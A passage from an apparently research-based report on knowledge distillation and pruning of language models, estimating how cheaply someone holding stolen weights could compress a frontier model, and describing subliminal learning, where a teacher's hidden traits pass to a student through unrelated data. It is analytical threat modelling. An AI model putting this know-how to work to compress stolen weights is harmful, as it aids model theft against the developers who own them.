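- a short phase of hidden-state matching, followed by the logit mixture

Both hidden-state methods matched the student's middle layer to the teacher's, with both vectors scaled to length 1. Scaling was necessary because the numbers in Gemma 3's hidden states grow from layer to layer, and a student with fewer layers can't reach the teacher's magnitudes.

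Within each student size, all four methods had the same total compute, so a method that used more compute per token trained on fewer tokens. Adding the hidden-state term throughout training raised the small student's compute per token by 2.7 per cent. The separate matching phase used 44 per cent as much compute per token as ordinary training, because it trained the lower half of the student and skipped the output layer. Guigon and colleagues counted the teacher's own compute as zero, since they had stored its outputs in advance. Running the teacher takes about the same compute with or without hidden states, so this omission barely affects the comparison.

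They also tuned the baseline as carefully as the new methods. For each student, they ran logit distillation at 12 combinations of learning rate, temperature and loss weight, then ran each of the two hidden-state methods at the same 12 combinations, with two settings per combination. Three more runs without a teacher brought the total to 63 per student.

### Perplexity and downstream results

For each method, the table shows the run with the lowest C4 loss. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity on held-out web text. The error rates are averages over five tests of common sense, simple science and word prediction: HellaSwag, PIQA, ARC-Easy, WinoGrande and LAMBADA.

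| Training | Loss, 123M | Error, 123M | Loss, 735M | Error, 735M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 3.063 | 49.6% | 2.639 | 39.7% |
| Logits | 3.005 | 47.9% | 2.609 | 38.3% |
| Logits and hidden states together | 3.005 | 47.7% | 2.608 | 38.5% |
| Hidden states first, then logits | 3.000 | 48.2% | 2.607 | 38.6% |

Logit distillation cut the average error by 1.7 points for the small student and 1.4 for the large one. Adding hidden states changed the error by at most 0.3 points and raised it in three of the four cases. On WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, both hidden-state methods lowered the small student's loss and raised the large one's.

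Differences this small are mostly noise. In another run of the 735-million-parameter student, the matching phase took 4 per cent of the compute instead of 1. Its C4 loss was 0.001 higher than in the run in the table, yet it beat the logit-only student on all five tests, with an average error of 37.6 per cent. With 24 such runs to choose from, one good result is weak evidence. Guigon and colleagues lacked the budget to repeat runs with different random seeds, so they checked whether gains recurred across settings, and found that those on the five tests did not.

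On C4 loss, they did. The two-phase method beat logit distillation in 44 of 48 paired runs, tied in three and lost in one. The average gain depended heavily on the learning rate, as the individual runs show:

| Peak learning rate | Reduction in loss, 123M | Reduction in loss, 735M |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0124 | 0.0164 |
| 0.0004 | 0.0095 | 0.0044 |
| 0.0016 | 0.0034 | 0.0010 |

The highest learning rate tried was also the best for logit distillation. Hidden states therefore helped most where the baseline was poorly tuned, and a trainer could gain far more by raising the learning rate than by matching them. An even higher rate might give a better baseline.

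### Why hidden states add so little

One possible explanation is that the logits already contain most of what a student can use. For the last layer, this is close to a mathematical fact, because the output head computes the logits as z = Ug + b, where g is the last hidden state, U is the head's matrix and b is an optional constant. Anyone with U and b can also compute g from the logits. If g has d numbers, the log-probabilities of d + 1 tokens are generally enough. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) confirmed this in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* on seven open-weight teachers whose last hidden states have 2,048 to 8,192 numbers. This may be why Kim and Rush gained nothing from matching the topmost layer in 2016.

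Hidden states and logits carry the same information here, but they aren't equally useful as training targets. When Khanbayov and Kurban trained a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 student only to match its teacher's last hidden state, its perplexity was 244,352, close to that of a model that gives all 262,144 tokens the same probability. When they turned the same hidden states into logits and trained on those, perplexity was 14.3. A likely reason is that matching vectors through a learned projection doesn't keep the student's output layer aligned with those vectors.

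The final logits at a position don't determine the hidden states of the middle layers, so those states may hold information that a student could use. Guigon and colleagues' experiments don't rule this out, because they covered only one teacher layer and two simple kinds of projection. The researchers suggest that extracting more information may take a substantially better method.

Their baseline may even have favoured hidden states, because they stored only the 128 highest logits at each position. In tests by Busbridge and colleagues, keeping 128 logits instead of 32,768 raised the student's loss by 0.11. Mixing in next-token prediction probably made the effect smaller in their comparison, but a trainer with the weights could use the full distribution, and hidden states would then add even less.

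The extra compute needed for the hidden-state term explains little of the result. The term raises compute per token by 2.7 per cent, which means about 2.6 per cent fewer tokens with the same total compute, too small a cut to hide a large gain. The extra compute may explain more of the difference from earlier studies, most of which compared methods at equal numbers of tokens and so did not account for it.

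Guigon and colleagues tested the effect of baseline tuning directly, and their learning-rate results support it. They did not test whether the difference between encoders and decoders matters, or whether matching works better on a model that has already been pretrained. They also suggest that early matching gives the student a better starting point without changing what it can eventually learn. This would be consistent with gains fading in well-tuned runs, but they did not test it.

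### The cost of storing hidden states

Storage was the reason for using a single layer. The teacher has 34 layers with 2,560 numbers each. At two bytes per number, and six bytes for each stored logit and its token number, the records for 168 billion tokens would take up:

| Stored for each token | Bytes per token | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 128 highest logits | 768 | 129 terabytes |
| One hidden layer | 5,120 | 860 terabytes |
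| All 34 hidden layers | 174,080 | 29 petabytes |

Reading the hidden states takes far fewer resources than storing them. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) describes software that copies the states out of a running model and slows the model by 0.4 to 6.8 per cent when it processes text in batches. A trainer who runs the teacher alongside the student does not need to store the states.

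Attention maps are harder to match. For a text of 2,048 tokens, each attention head produces a table of about 4 million numbers. Modern training software uses FlashAttention, which computes attention without storing these tables, so it can't be used when the tables have to be matched. *A Token is Worth over 1,000 Tokens* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports speeds on eight Nvidia H800 processors of 146,000 tokens per second for ordinary training and 65,000 for a version of TinyBERT's method adapted to a decoder.

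### Gains in larger students

Hidden states did help in several recent experiments. In *DistillLens* (2026), the student matches the token probabilities that the teacher's intermediate layers would give if passed directly to its output layer. Matching five layers raised the score by 3.56 points to 21.12, though the gain depended on the number of layers matched.

*Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* offers a more direct comparison. The researchers fine-tuned the 36-layer Qwen3-8B on half of HellaSwag, and it reached 76.95 per cent accuracy on the other half. They then made students by copying 9, 18 or 24 of its layers and trained them on the same half as Qwen3-8B.

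| Training | 9 layers | 18 layers | 24 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 29.53% | 42.99% | 57.20% |
| Logits | 33.75% | 52.15% | 62.79% |
| Logits and hidden states | 36.18% | 55.14% | 64.75% |

Matching hidden states added 2 to 3 points at every size. The result covers one benchmark, on which the students also trained, and the experimenters don't report matching compute or tuning the logit baseline separately.

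Hao and colleagues provide stronger evidence. Their method, Low-Rank Clone, builds each student weight matrix by multiplying the teacher's matrix by a smaller trainable one. The student is also trained to match the teacher's activations inside every layer, in addition to the usual logit and next-token losses. A 1.7-billion-parameter student trained this way from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 20 billion tokens averaged 64.98 on nine benchmarks, compared with 63.17 for Qwen3-1.7B, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens. The 20 billion figure excludes the tokens used to train the teacher.

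Hao and colleagues isolated the effect of activation matching by removing it and keeping the inherited weights. The student then took more than twice as long to reach a next-token loss of 3.0. They measured training time, so the comparison includes the time spent computing the matching terms. Nearly all the lasting benefit came from the feed-forward parts of each layer, which process each token separately. Dropping any one attention term left the loss the same or slightly lower, while dropping the most useful feed-forward term raised it from 2.639 to 2.677. These test runs used only 2.5 billion tokens, so they can't show whether the benefit would last through a training run as long as that of Guigon and colleagues.

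These larger students also started from their teacher's weights. Their layers already represented text much as the teacher's did, so they had less to learn before the hidden states became useful targets. Guigon and colleagues' students started from random weights. The difference in starting weights may explain the different results better than size does, but no experiment has varied the two separately.

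Results from students below one billion parameters are weak evidence about an 8-billion-parameter student. The best loss improved by 0.005 for the smaller student and 0.002 for the larger, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the ratio of teacher to student size also fell from 27 to 4.5. The students learned only to predict English web text. A frontier model's middle layers might hold more useful information for mathematics, code or long reasoning, which Guigon and colleagues did not test.

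Starting from the teacher's weights is also the obvious choice for a thief. *Boomerang Distillation Enables Zero-Shot Model Size Interpolation* (2025) describes a further use for hidden states in students that start this way. Its cosine loss keeps each student layer's output close to that of the block of teacher layers it replaces. The trainer can later put some of the original blocks back to get models of intermediate sizes without training each one.

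## Minitron and pruning a large model into a small one

To prune a teacher into a student, the trainer removes the parts that matter least, then trains the rest until it works well again. Nvidia calls its version Minitron. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2024) applied it to Nvidia's 15.6-billion-parameter model, Nemotron-4.

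### Ranking the parts and cutting them out

Nemotron-4 has 32 layers. Each layer has 48 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a feed-forward block of 24,576 neurons. The hidden state passed between layers is a list of 6,144 numbers, and each position in the list is an embedding channel. Depth pruning removes whole layers, while width pruning removes heads, neurons or channels.

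To decide what to remove, the trainer runs 1,024 samples of text through the model and records its activations, the numbers it computes on the way. For a neuron i, let aᵢ,b be the average size of its activation over the tokens of sample b. Its importance is

Iᵢ = √(Σ_b aᵢ,b²)

A neuron that averages 3 on one sample and 4 on another scores 5. One that averages 0.3 and 0.4 scores 0.5, so it goes first. Heads and channels get similar scores from the outputs of the attention and normalisation steps. For a layer, the trainer can delete it and see how much perplexity rises, or compare the directions of the vectors that enter and leave it:

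importance of a layer = 1 − average of cos(x_in, x_out)

A layer scores close to zero if it barely changes the direction of the vector. Most of these measurements need only forward passes, so they take little compute compared with training.

A feed-forward block computes W₂·δ(W₁x), where W₁ and W₂ are matrices and δ is a fixed non-linear function. Pruning neuron i deletes row i of W₁ and column i of W₂. In the 8-billion-parameter Minitron model, each pair of matrices has 134 million numbers, down from 302 million before pruning.

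Only someone with the weights can prune a model this way, because the scores depend on internal activations and the student is made from pieces of the teacher's matrices. An API customer could prune an open-weight model and train it on the API's text, but the inherited knowledge would come from the open-weight model.

A pruned model performs very poorly until it is retrained. Just after pruning to 8 billion parameters, the loss on held-out text was about 7.2, a perplexity of roughly 1,300. Retraining a similar model on 1.8 billion tokens lowered the loss to 2.05, a perplexity of 7.8. A model of about the same size trained from random weights reached only 3.95 after this short run.

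Many shapes fit the same parameter budget, so Muralidharan and colleagues compared 15 candidates for the 8-billion-parameter model and 18 for a 4-billion one. They briefly retrained each candidate before choosing, because the rankings kept changing for about the first 300 steps. They then retrained the best candidates using the original model's token probabilities as the only target. Also matching the teacher's hidden states helped only when they had removed many layers.

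### The savings in 2024

The table compares the finished models with their teacher and with Nemotron-3, an older Nvidia model trained from scratch. MMLU tests academic knowledge, HellaSwag tests common sense, and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | MMLU | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 | 15.6 billion | 8 trillion | 66.6 | 84.6 | 48.5 |
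| Minitron 8B | 8.3 billion | 94 billion | 63.8 | 80.7 | 51.3 |
| Minitron 4B | 4.2 billion | 94 billion | 58.6 | 75.0 | 24.1 |
| Nemotron-3 8B | 8.5 billion | 3.8 trillion | 54.7 | 78.5 | 24.0 |

Minitron 8B used 40 times fewer training tokens than Nemotron-3 8B and scored 9 points higher on MMLU. Some of that gain probably comes from the newer generation's better data and design rather than from pruning. The 4-billion-parameter model keeps most of the teacher's MMLU score but only half of its mathematics score.

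The saving in compute is smaller than the saving in tokens, since the teacher has to score every token of the retraining text. If we count operations as we did for the Gemma models, a 40-fold saving in tokens becomes a saving in compute of about 25-fold for the 8-billion-parameter model and 18-fold for the 4-billion one. Muralidharan and colleagues give a saving of only 1.8 times for the whole family of three models, because training the largest takes most of the compute. A thief doesn't have to train the largest model, so the 25-fold and 18-fold figures are the relevant ones.

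### Inherited weights and the teacher's guidance

A pruned student benefits from its teacher first through the weights it keeps and then through the soft targets used in retraining. Muralidharan and colleagues separated these two effects in 4-billion-parameter students.

| Starting weights | Retraining | Tokens | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary | 150 billion | 46.22 | 24.36 |
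| Random | Ordinary | 400 billion | 48.23 | 26.24 |
| Pruned from 15B | Ordinary | 150 billion | 50.85 | 24.57 |
| Pruned from 15B | With teacher | 100 billion | 51.04 | 37.81 |
| Pruned from Minitron 8B | With teacher | 100 billion | 52.04 | 42.45 |

Starting from inherited weights raised the HellaSwag score by 4.6 points but left MMLU at chance (25 per cent). Training on the teacher's probabilities then raised MMLU by 13.2 points and HellaSwag by only 0.2. The MMLU jump may exaggerate the gain in knowledge, because small models often score at chance until they can handle multiple-choice questions.

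The runs with 100 and 150 billion tokens are meant to use equal compute. But by the study's operation counts, a 15-billion-parameter teacher more than doubles the compute per token for a student this small, so the students without a teacher should have had about 220 billion tokens to match. This hardly matters for the randomly initialized student, which was still near chance on MMLU after 400 billion tokens, but it leaves some doubt about how far the pruned student with ordinary training fell behind.

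The last row shows that pruning from 15 to 8 and then to 4 billion parameters gave 4.6 more points on MMLU than pruning directly to 4 billion, though the intermediate model had to be retrained before the second step. In that step, the original 15-billion model was a better teacher than Minitron 8B, so there was no sign of a capacity gap at these sizes.

The table omits a student that starts from random weights and learns from a teacher. Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) tested this combination in *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, where they cut Mistral NeMo, an open-weight model, from 12 billion parameters to 8 billion. When both students learned from the teacher, the pruned one started far ahead of the random one. Training the pruned student on the teacher's probabilities also beat ordinary training. The paper reports these results as training curves without final scores,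 so the ranking is clearer than the size of each effect. For a cut this mild, someone who has the weights would do better to both prune and distil than to do only one.

In some models, nearly all of the benefit comes from the inherited weights. *On Multilingual Encoder Language Model Compression for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) found that small encoders initialized with teacher weights did only slightly worse without distillation, while randomly initialized ones did much worse.

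### Sheared LLaMA

Xia, Gao and colleagues (2023) provide a second measurement in *Sheared LLaMA*. They pruned Meta's LLaMA2-7B to 2.7 and 1.3 billion parameters and retrained the smaller models without a teacher.

Their method learns what to remove instead of scoring it once. Every layer, head, neuron and channel gets a mask z, which training pushes towards 0 (remove) or 1 (keep). To end up with exactly H heads in a layer, for instance, they add a penalty to the loss:

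λ(Σz − H) + φ(Σz − H)²

Training adjusts λ and φ until the masks add up to H, at which point the penalty disappears. This stage is about five times slower than ordinary training, so Xia and colleagues used only 0.4 billion tokens for it, followed by 50 billion tokens of ordinary next-token training.

The 2.7-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7 on 11 tasks, against 55.7 for OpenLLaMA-3B-v2, which was trained from scratch on a trillion tokens. The 1.3-billion-parameter model averaged 51.0, against 50.0 for TinyLlama, which is slightly smaller and was trained on 3 trillion tokens. Xia and colleagues report using 3 per cent of the compute that training from scratch would take. OpenLLaMA and TinyLlama used different data and designs, so these are not controlled comparisons.

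On MMLU, though, the 2.7-billion-parameter model scored 26.4, close to chance, while LLaMA2-7B scored 46.6. The Minitron student that inherited weights but had no teacher did similarly. Xia and colleagues decided against distillation because of the compute needed to run the teacher, but the Minitron results suggest that the extra compute is worthwhile for the kind of knowledge MMLU tests.

They also lacked LLaMA2's training data, so they used RedPajama, a public imitation of the first LLaMA's training data. The pruned model relearned different kinds of text at different speeds. It soon predicted code better than a comparable model trained from scratch was expected to, but it lagged on general web text. Xia and colleagues therefore had the software adjust the mixture during training, which a thief could also do with public data. The share of one large web collection rose from 15 to 49 per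 cent.

### Compressing other companies' models

The work of Sreenivas and colleagues at Nvidia is the published case closest to a thief's position. They had the weights of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral NeMo 12B but not the training data, which Meta and Mistral had kept private, so they used a curated dataset of their own.

The original models were poor teachers on this unfamiliar text. Sreenivas and colleagues suspect that the tokens occur with different frequencies in the two datasets, which makes the teacher's probabilities less accurate. They therefore fine-tune the teacher on the new dataset before distillation, using about 100 billion tokens and a fifth of its original peak learning rate. This step, which they call teacher correction, lowered the validation loss by more than 6 per cent. The teacher can also be corrected while the student trains, and the student can be pruned from either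 the original or the corrected teacher.

The next table gives results before instruction tuning. HumanEval tests programming.

| Model | Parameters | Student's training tokens | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral NeMo | 12.2 billion | not published | 69.0 | 56.4 | 23.8 |
| Pruned Mistral NeMo | 8.4 billion | 380 billion | 69.5 | 58.5 | 36.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 65.3 | 48.6 | 24.8 |
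| Llama 3.1, width-pruned | 4.5 billion | 94 billion | 60.5 | 41.2 | not given |
| Llama 3.1, depth-pruned | 4.5 billion | 94 billion | 58.7 | 16.8 | not given |

The pruned Mistral model beat Llama 3.1 8B on all three tests, although its own training used about one-fortieth as many tokens. It also beat its teacher by 12 points in programming, which Sreenivas and colleagues attribute to the dataset. Good data therefore accounts for some of the result, and a thief without Nvidia's collection might do worse.

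The depth-pruned Llama was the faster student, serving 2.7 times as many requests as the original, compared with 1.8 times for the width-pruned one. But it lost most of its mathematical ability, although instruction tuning later narrowed the gap. After tuning, the width-pruned model scored 79.8 on GSM8K, against 83.8 for Meta's tuned Llama 3.1 8B. Its programming score was much further behind, at 47.0 against 72.6. Meta and Nvidia used different tuning data, so pruning may not explain the whole difference.

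Teacher correction can take a lot of compute. For the pruned Llama models, fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter teacher on 100 billion tokens took 4.8 × 10²¹ operations, more than the 4.0 × 10²¹ for training the student and running the teacher to score its training data. For the Mistral model, pruning and distillation used 40 times less compute than training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, but only about 20 times less when the correction and scoring are counted.

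Correcting a larger teacher takes more compute. A teacher that uses a trillion parameters for every token would take 6 × 10²³ operations to correct, nearly as many as training an 8-billion-parameter model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens (7.2 × 10²³). Correcting a mixture of experts that uses 50 billion parameters per token would take a twentieth as much compute as correcting the trillion-parameter teacher. Sreenivas and colleagues suggest that fewer tokens or LoRA might be enough, but they didn't test either. A thief might also avoid the need for correction by having the teacher write the training text, since its probabilities should be reliable on its own text.

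### Pruning finished models

The 2024 experiments began with base models, but a thief would probably steal a finished model, already trained to follow instructions and reason. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes a closer parallel. Nvidia pretrained a 12-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens, put it through several stages of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and only then pruned it to 9 billion. Nvidia chose that size so the model could handle 128,000 tokens of text on a single A10G processor with 22 gibibytes of memory. The smaller model matched or beat Qwen3-8B in accuracy, so it evidently kept its ability to reason, but pruning removed only a quarter of the parameters.

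Nemotron Nano 2 also has an unusual design, which mixes attention with Mamba layers, as the models in *Nemotron-H* (2025) do. Mamba layers carry a running summary of the text instead of comparing each token with all earlier ones. *Minitron-SSM* (2025) extends pruning to these layers and cuts the 8-billion-parameter Nemotron-H model to 4 billion, using the larger model's tuned version as the teacher for instruction training. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) applies the recipe to a Polish-language model. The general procedure seems to carry over to other architectures, though a thief with an unfamiliar one would have to work out which parts can be removed.

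### Removing experts

There is a cheaper way to prune a mixture of experts. In each layer, a small router scores a set of feed-forward networks, the experts, and sends the token to the k with the highest scores. If gᵢ is the router's weight for expert i and Eᵢ(h) is that expert's output for the hidden state h, the layer computes

y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(h), summed over the k chosen experts

*How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning* (2026) describes the basic procedure, which is to run a sample of text through the model, score the experts in each layer and delete the lowest-scoring ones, without retraining.

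In *REAP the Experts*, Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025) score each expert by both the router's weight and the size of the expert's output. An expert with a high router weight but almost no output therefore ranks low. They tested models from 20 billion to a trillion parameters. With half their experts removed, Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi-K2 generated code almost as well as before. This result covers only code generation, and other abilities may depend on the deleted experts.

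An alternative to deleting experts is to merge similar ones. Lasby and colleagues found merging worse for generating text, because the router can no longer control the merged experts separately. *DPMA* (2026) adds a third option, absorption, which deletes an expert's parameters but keeps its place in the router. When the router selects that place, other experts process the token. DPMA learns the mixture of deletion, merging and absorption for each layer during training.

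For a thief, pruning experts is the way to shrink a mixture of experts that takes the least computation, and it reaches the frontier scale that Minitron's experiments don't. The pruned model needs less memory but just as much computation to run, since the router still picks k experts for each token. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model without half its experts would still take up more than 500 gigabytes, which fits on fewer servers than the full model but is too large for a laptop.

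### When a fresh student does better

The harder a trainer prunes, the less of the teacher remains, and at some point a new student whose design the trainer chooses freely should perform better. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, looked for that point without using a teacher in the retraining. They trained a model with the design of Llama 3.1 8B on 200 billion tokens, pruned it to several sizes and retrained each pruned model on 50 billion tokens. They also trained models of the same shapes from random weights on the same 50 billion tokens. The figures below are average accuracies on eight tests of common sense, science and reading.

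| Parameters | Depth-pruned | Fresh, same shape | Width-pruned | Fresh, same shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 billion | 64.4 | 60.7 | 66.3 | 59.9 |
| about 3 billion | 56.4 | 55.2 | 64.9 | 56.9 |
| about 2 billion | 51.7 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 56.0 |
| 1.5 billion | 48.1 | 48.3 | 59.3 | 54.2 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the benefit of pruning nearly vanishes once 81 per cent of the parameters are removed, but their figures support this only for depth pruning. Width pruning still gained 5.1 points at that size.

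A trainer starting from scratch can choose the better shape, so the table also allows a rough comparison between the depth-pruned student and a fresh student with the width-pruned shape. At about 3 billion parameters, the depth-pruned student scored 56.4 and the fresh student 56.9. The fresh student led by 4.3 points at 2 billion and by 6.1 at 1.5 billion. Depth pruning therefore has no advantage over starting from scratch once about two-thirds of the model is gone. One reason is that the smallest depth-pruned model keeps only 2 of 32 layers, and its full-width vocabulary tables take up about a billion of its 1.5 billion parameters. The width-pruned student beat fresh students of both shapes at every size.

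More training narrows the gap. Given 250 billion tokens, the fresh 4.5-billion-parameter models scored 66.2 and 67.5, ahead of the pruned models with the same shapes. At that size, then, the inherited weights helped less than 200 billion tokens of extra training. Models pruned with two other methods, including Sheared LLaMA's, still led by 0.6 and 1.4 points. Weights from a stronger parent may help more. When Xu and colleagues pruned layers from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which had trained on 15 trillion tokens, the student led by 12.1 points after 10 billion tokens of retraining, compared with 10.9 points with their weaker parent.

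Pruned students can do badly whatever the method if they get very little training. *KDFP* (2026) reports that students made by dropping layers performed very poorly on its training budgets, and uses small pretrained models as students instead. In *Wiring Beats Blending* (2026), a plainly pruned student trained on 30 million tokens did worse with a teacher (an error score of 103.5) than without one (93.9). When the trainers first adjusted the remaining weights to compensate for what they had removed, the teacher improved the score from 88.2 to 80.8. Newer models may also be harder to compress. *Choose Your Model Size* (2025) found that models cut to 40 per cent of their original size were of limited use even after fine-tuning, and suggests that longer training packs more information into each weight.

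All of these cuts are much smaller than the one needed to turn a frontier model into one that runs on a laptop. Going from a trillion parameters to 8 billion removes more than 99 per cent of them. Seven successive halvings would be enough, but with 94 billion tokens of retraining per step and the original as teacher throughout, they would take about 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations for a dense model. This is more than twice as many as training an 8-billion-parameter model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens. A mixture of experts would need far fewer, but none of these studies pruned a model by this much.

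At that ratio, a thief would probably do better to download a good 8-billion-parameter model and distil into it, and an API customer can start from the same model. Pruning therefore gives the thief the clearest advantage when the student can be a half or a quarter of the teacher's size, and much less advantage when the student has to fit on a laptop.

### Subliminal learning

A student's starting weights can also affect whether it picks up a teacher's traits. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a teacher's trait passes to a student through text that seems unrelated to the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a version in which experimenters instruct a teacher to be obsessed with cats, have it continue sequences of numbers, and then fine-tune a student on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes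 names cats. Cloud and colleagues observed the effect in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 models and Qwen2.5-7B. It appeared when the student and teacher had started from the same weights, and largely disappeared when they had not.

A short calculation shows why shared weights could matter when the trait comes from fine-tuning. Let d be the small change that fine-tuning made to the teacher's weights, and J the matrix that translates small changes in weights into changes in output on some unrelated text. The teacher's outputs on that text then differ from the original model's by about Jd. A student with the original weights takes a small step, of size η, to reduce the squared difference. Its weights change by ηJᵀJd, and the overlap with the teacher's own change is

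d · (ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖²

This is never negative, so the student moves towards the teacher or not at all, whatever the text is about. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds.

The cause is in dispute. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to fine-tuning with LoRA. The study used open-weight models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its API fine-tunes models.

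These experiments only loosely resemble pruning. A pruned student keeps part of the teacher's final weights, while the students in the experiments were complete models with the teacher's starting weights. Pruning also changes the weights far more than the small steps in the calculation do. A pruned student may well inherit its teacher's preferences or hidden flaws, but it can do so directly, through the weights it keeps and the probabilities it trains on.

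The effect also doesn't suggest that a pruned student would gain extra ability from unrelated text. A liking for cats is a small shift in behaviour that the student could already produce, unlike skill in mathematics or programming. If an API customer's student comes from a different model family than the teacher, it will probably learn mainly what the teacher's text shows.

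## Qwen3 and scoring the student's own text

In use, a language model continues its own text, but the students described so far trained mostly on text written by people or a teacher. A small student sometimes picks a token that its teacher would almost never pick. It then has to continue from a prefix unlike those it trained on, which makes further mistakes more likely. *On-Policy Distillation*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in October 2025, calls this compounding error and notes that it is especially severe over long sequences.

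The longer the output, the more likely it is to contain such a slip. If a student has a one in a thousand chance of slipping at each token, roughly 82 per cent of its 200-token outputs will contain no slip, but only 0.7 per cent of its 5,000-token outputs will. Reasoning models often write 5,000 tokens before they answer.

Soft targets on fixed text don't solve the problem, because the student still trains on prefixes it didn't generate. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher scores it.

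### How the teacher scores a text

Each round of training has three steps:

1. The student samples an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher processes the prompt and the answer in one forward pass, which gives the probability it would have assigned to each token of the answer.
3. The trainer updates the student, making tokens more likely where the teacher's probability was higher than the student's and less likely where it was lower.

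The loss is the reverse KL divergence, written as a sum over tokens:

KL(Q‖P) = E[Σₜ (log qₜ − log pₜ)], with the text drawn from the student

Here qₜ and pₜ are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token t of the student's text. The token's score is Aₜ = log pₜ − log qₜ, and the usual training gradient is

−E[Σₜ Aₜ ∇ log qₜ]

Suppose a question asks how many whole ice cubes are left in a hot frying pan. The answer is zero because they melt, but the student treats it as a sum and begins "We add up". With invented probabilities, the scores are:

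| Token | Student | Teacher | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| We | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.18 |
| add | 0.40 | 0.02 | −3.00 |
| up | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |

The scores sum to −2.76, so the divergence estimate from this text is 2.76. Training makes "add" much less likely after "We" and barely changes the probabilities of the other two tokens. "Up" gets no penalty because the teacher would also write it after "We add". Thinking Machines found the same pattern when a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored a 4-billion-parameter student's answer to a question of this kind. The teacher penalised the tokens that began a wrong line of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from them.

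The alternative is reinforcement learning, which typically rewards a model for reaching the right result. It would give this whole answer a single grade, without showing where the mistake was.

The gradient above is a simplification. Each token affects which tokens come later, so the exact gradient would also credit it with their scores. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that leaving out the later scores biases the gradient but makes it much less noisy. The worst-case variance then grows with the square of the text's length instead of the fourth power. Thinking Machines tried including later scores and saw no improvement.

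Once the student matches the teacher, every token's score is exactly zero, so the method has none of the noise that remains when fine-tuning on sampled text. That noise can make a model worse. When Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own answers, its score on an instruction-following test fell at every practical learning rate, possibly because each finite batch pushes the model slightly away from where it started, and the text then no longer quite matches what the model would write.

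The idea is older than large language models. In DAgger, an imitation-learning algorithm from 2010, a teacher evaluated the situations that the student's own actions led to. Two projects applied the idea to language models in 2023. For MiniLLM, Yuxian Gu and colleagues trained students on the reverse KL divergence. For generalised knowledge distillation (GKD), Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues compared several divergences on text the students had written.

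### The comparison on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model

Alibaba's Qwen team used on-policy distillation for the six smaller models in its Qwen3 family. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the largest models went through four stages of training after pretraining, two of them reinforcement learning. The team first trained the smaller models on text from larger Qwen models. The smaller models then generated their own answers, on which the team trained them to match the logits of Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for each token.

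To test the second phase, the Qwen team took an 8-billion-parameter student that had finished the first phase and continued training it in two ways, using only mathematics and programming prompts. AIME and MATH-500 test mathematics, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and GPQA-Diamond tests science.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
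| Teacher's text only | 55.0 | 42.8 | 92.4 | 42.0 | 55.6 | not published |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 94.8 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 97.0 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave better results on every test with a tenth of the GPU hours. The two possible teachers score 81.4 and 85.7 on AIME 2024, so the student closed between 63 and 73 per cent of the gap to its teacher that remained after training on text.

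The Qwen team also claims that distillation expanded the range of problems the student could solve. With 64 attempts per problem, the distilled student solved 93.3 per cent of AIME 2024 and 86.7 per cent of AIME 2025, up from 90.0 and 83.3 per cent before distillation. Reinforcement learning left both figures unchanged. However, each year's AIME has 30 problems, so the distilled student solved only one more problem from each year.

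The 1,800 hours don't include the reinforcement learning that made the teacher good. A thief wouldn't have to pay for that training, so the tenfold saving is a reasonable guide to what a thief would save compared with training a small model by reinforcement learning. It is a weaker guide to the thief's advantage over an API customer, who could keep buying the teacher's text, because the comparison doesn't include a student that simply trained on more of that text.

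### The Thinking Machines replication

Thinking Machines estimated how much more computation that missing option would take to raise a student's score on AIME 2024 from 60 to 70 per cent. The student, Qwen3-8B-Base, had reached 60 per cent after fine-tuning on 400,000 prompts with answers from QwQ-32B, an earlier Qwen reasoning model.

| Further training | AIME 2024 | Teacher's operations | Student's operations |
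|---|---|---|---|
| More text, to 2 million prompts | about 70% (extrapolated) | 3.4 × 10²¹ | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
| On-policy distillation, 150 steps | 70% | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ | 8.2 × 10¹⁹ |

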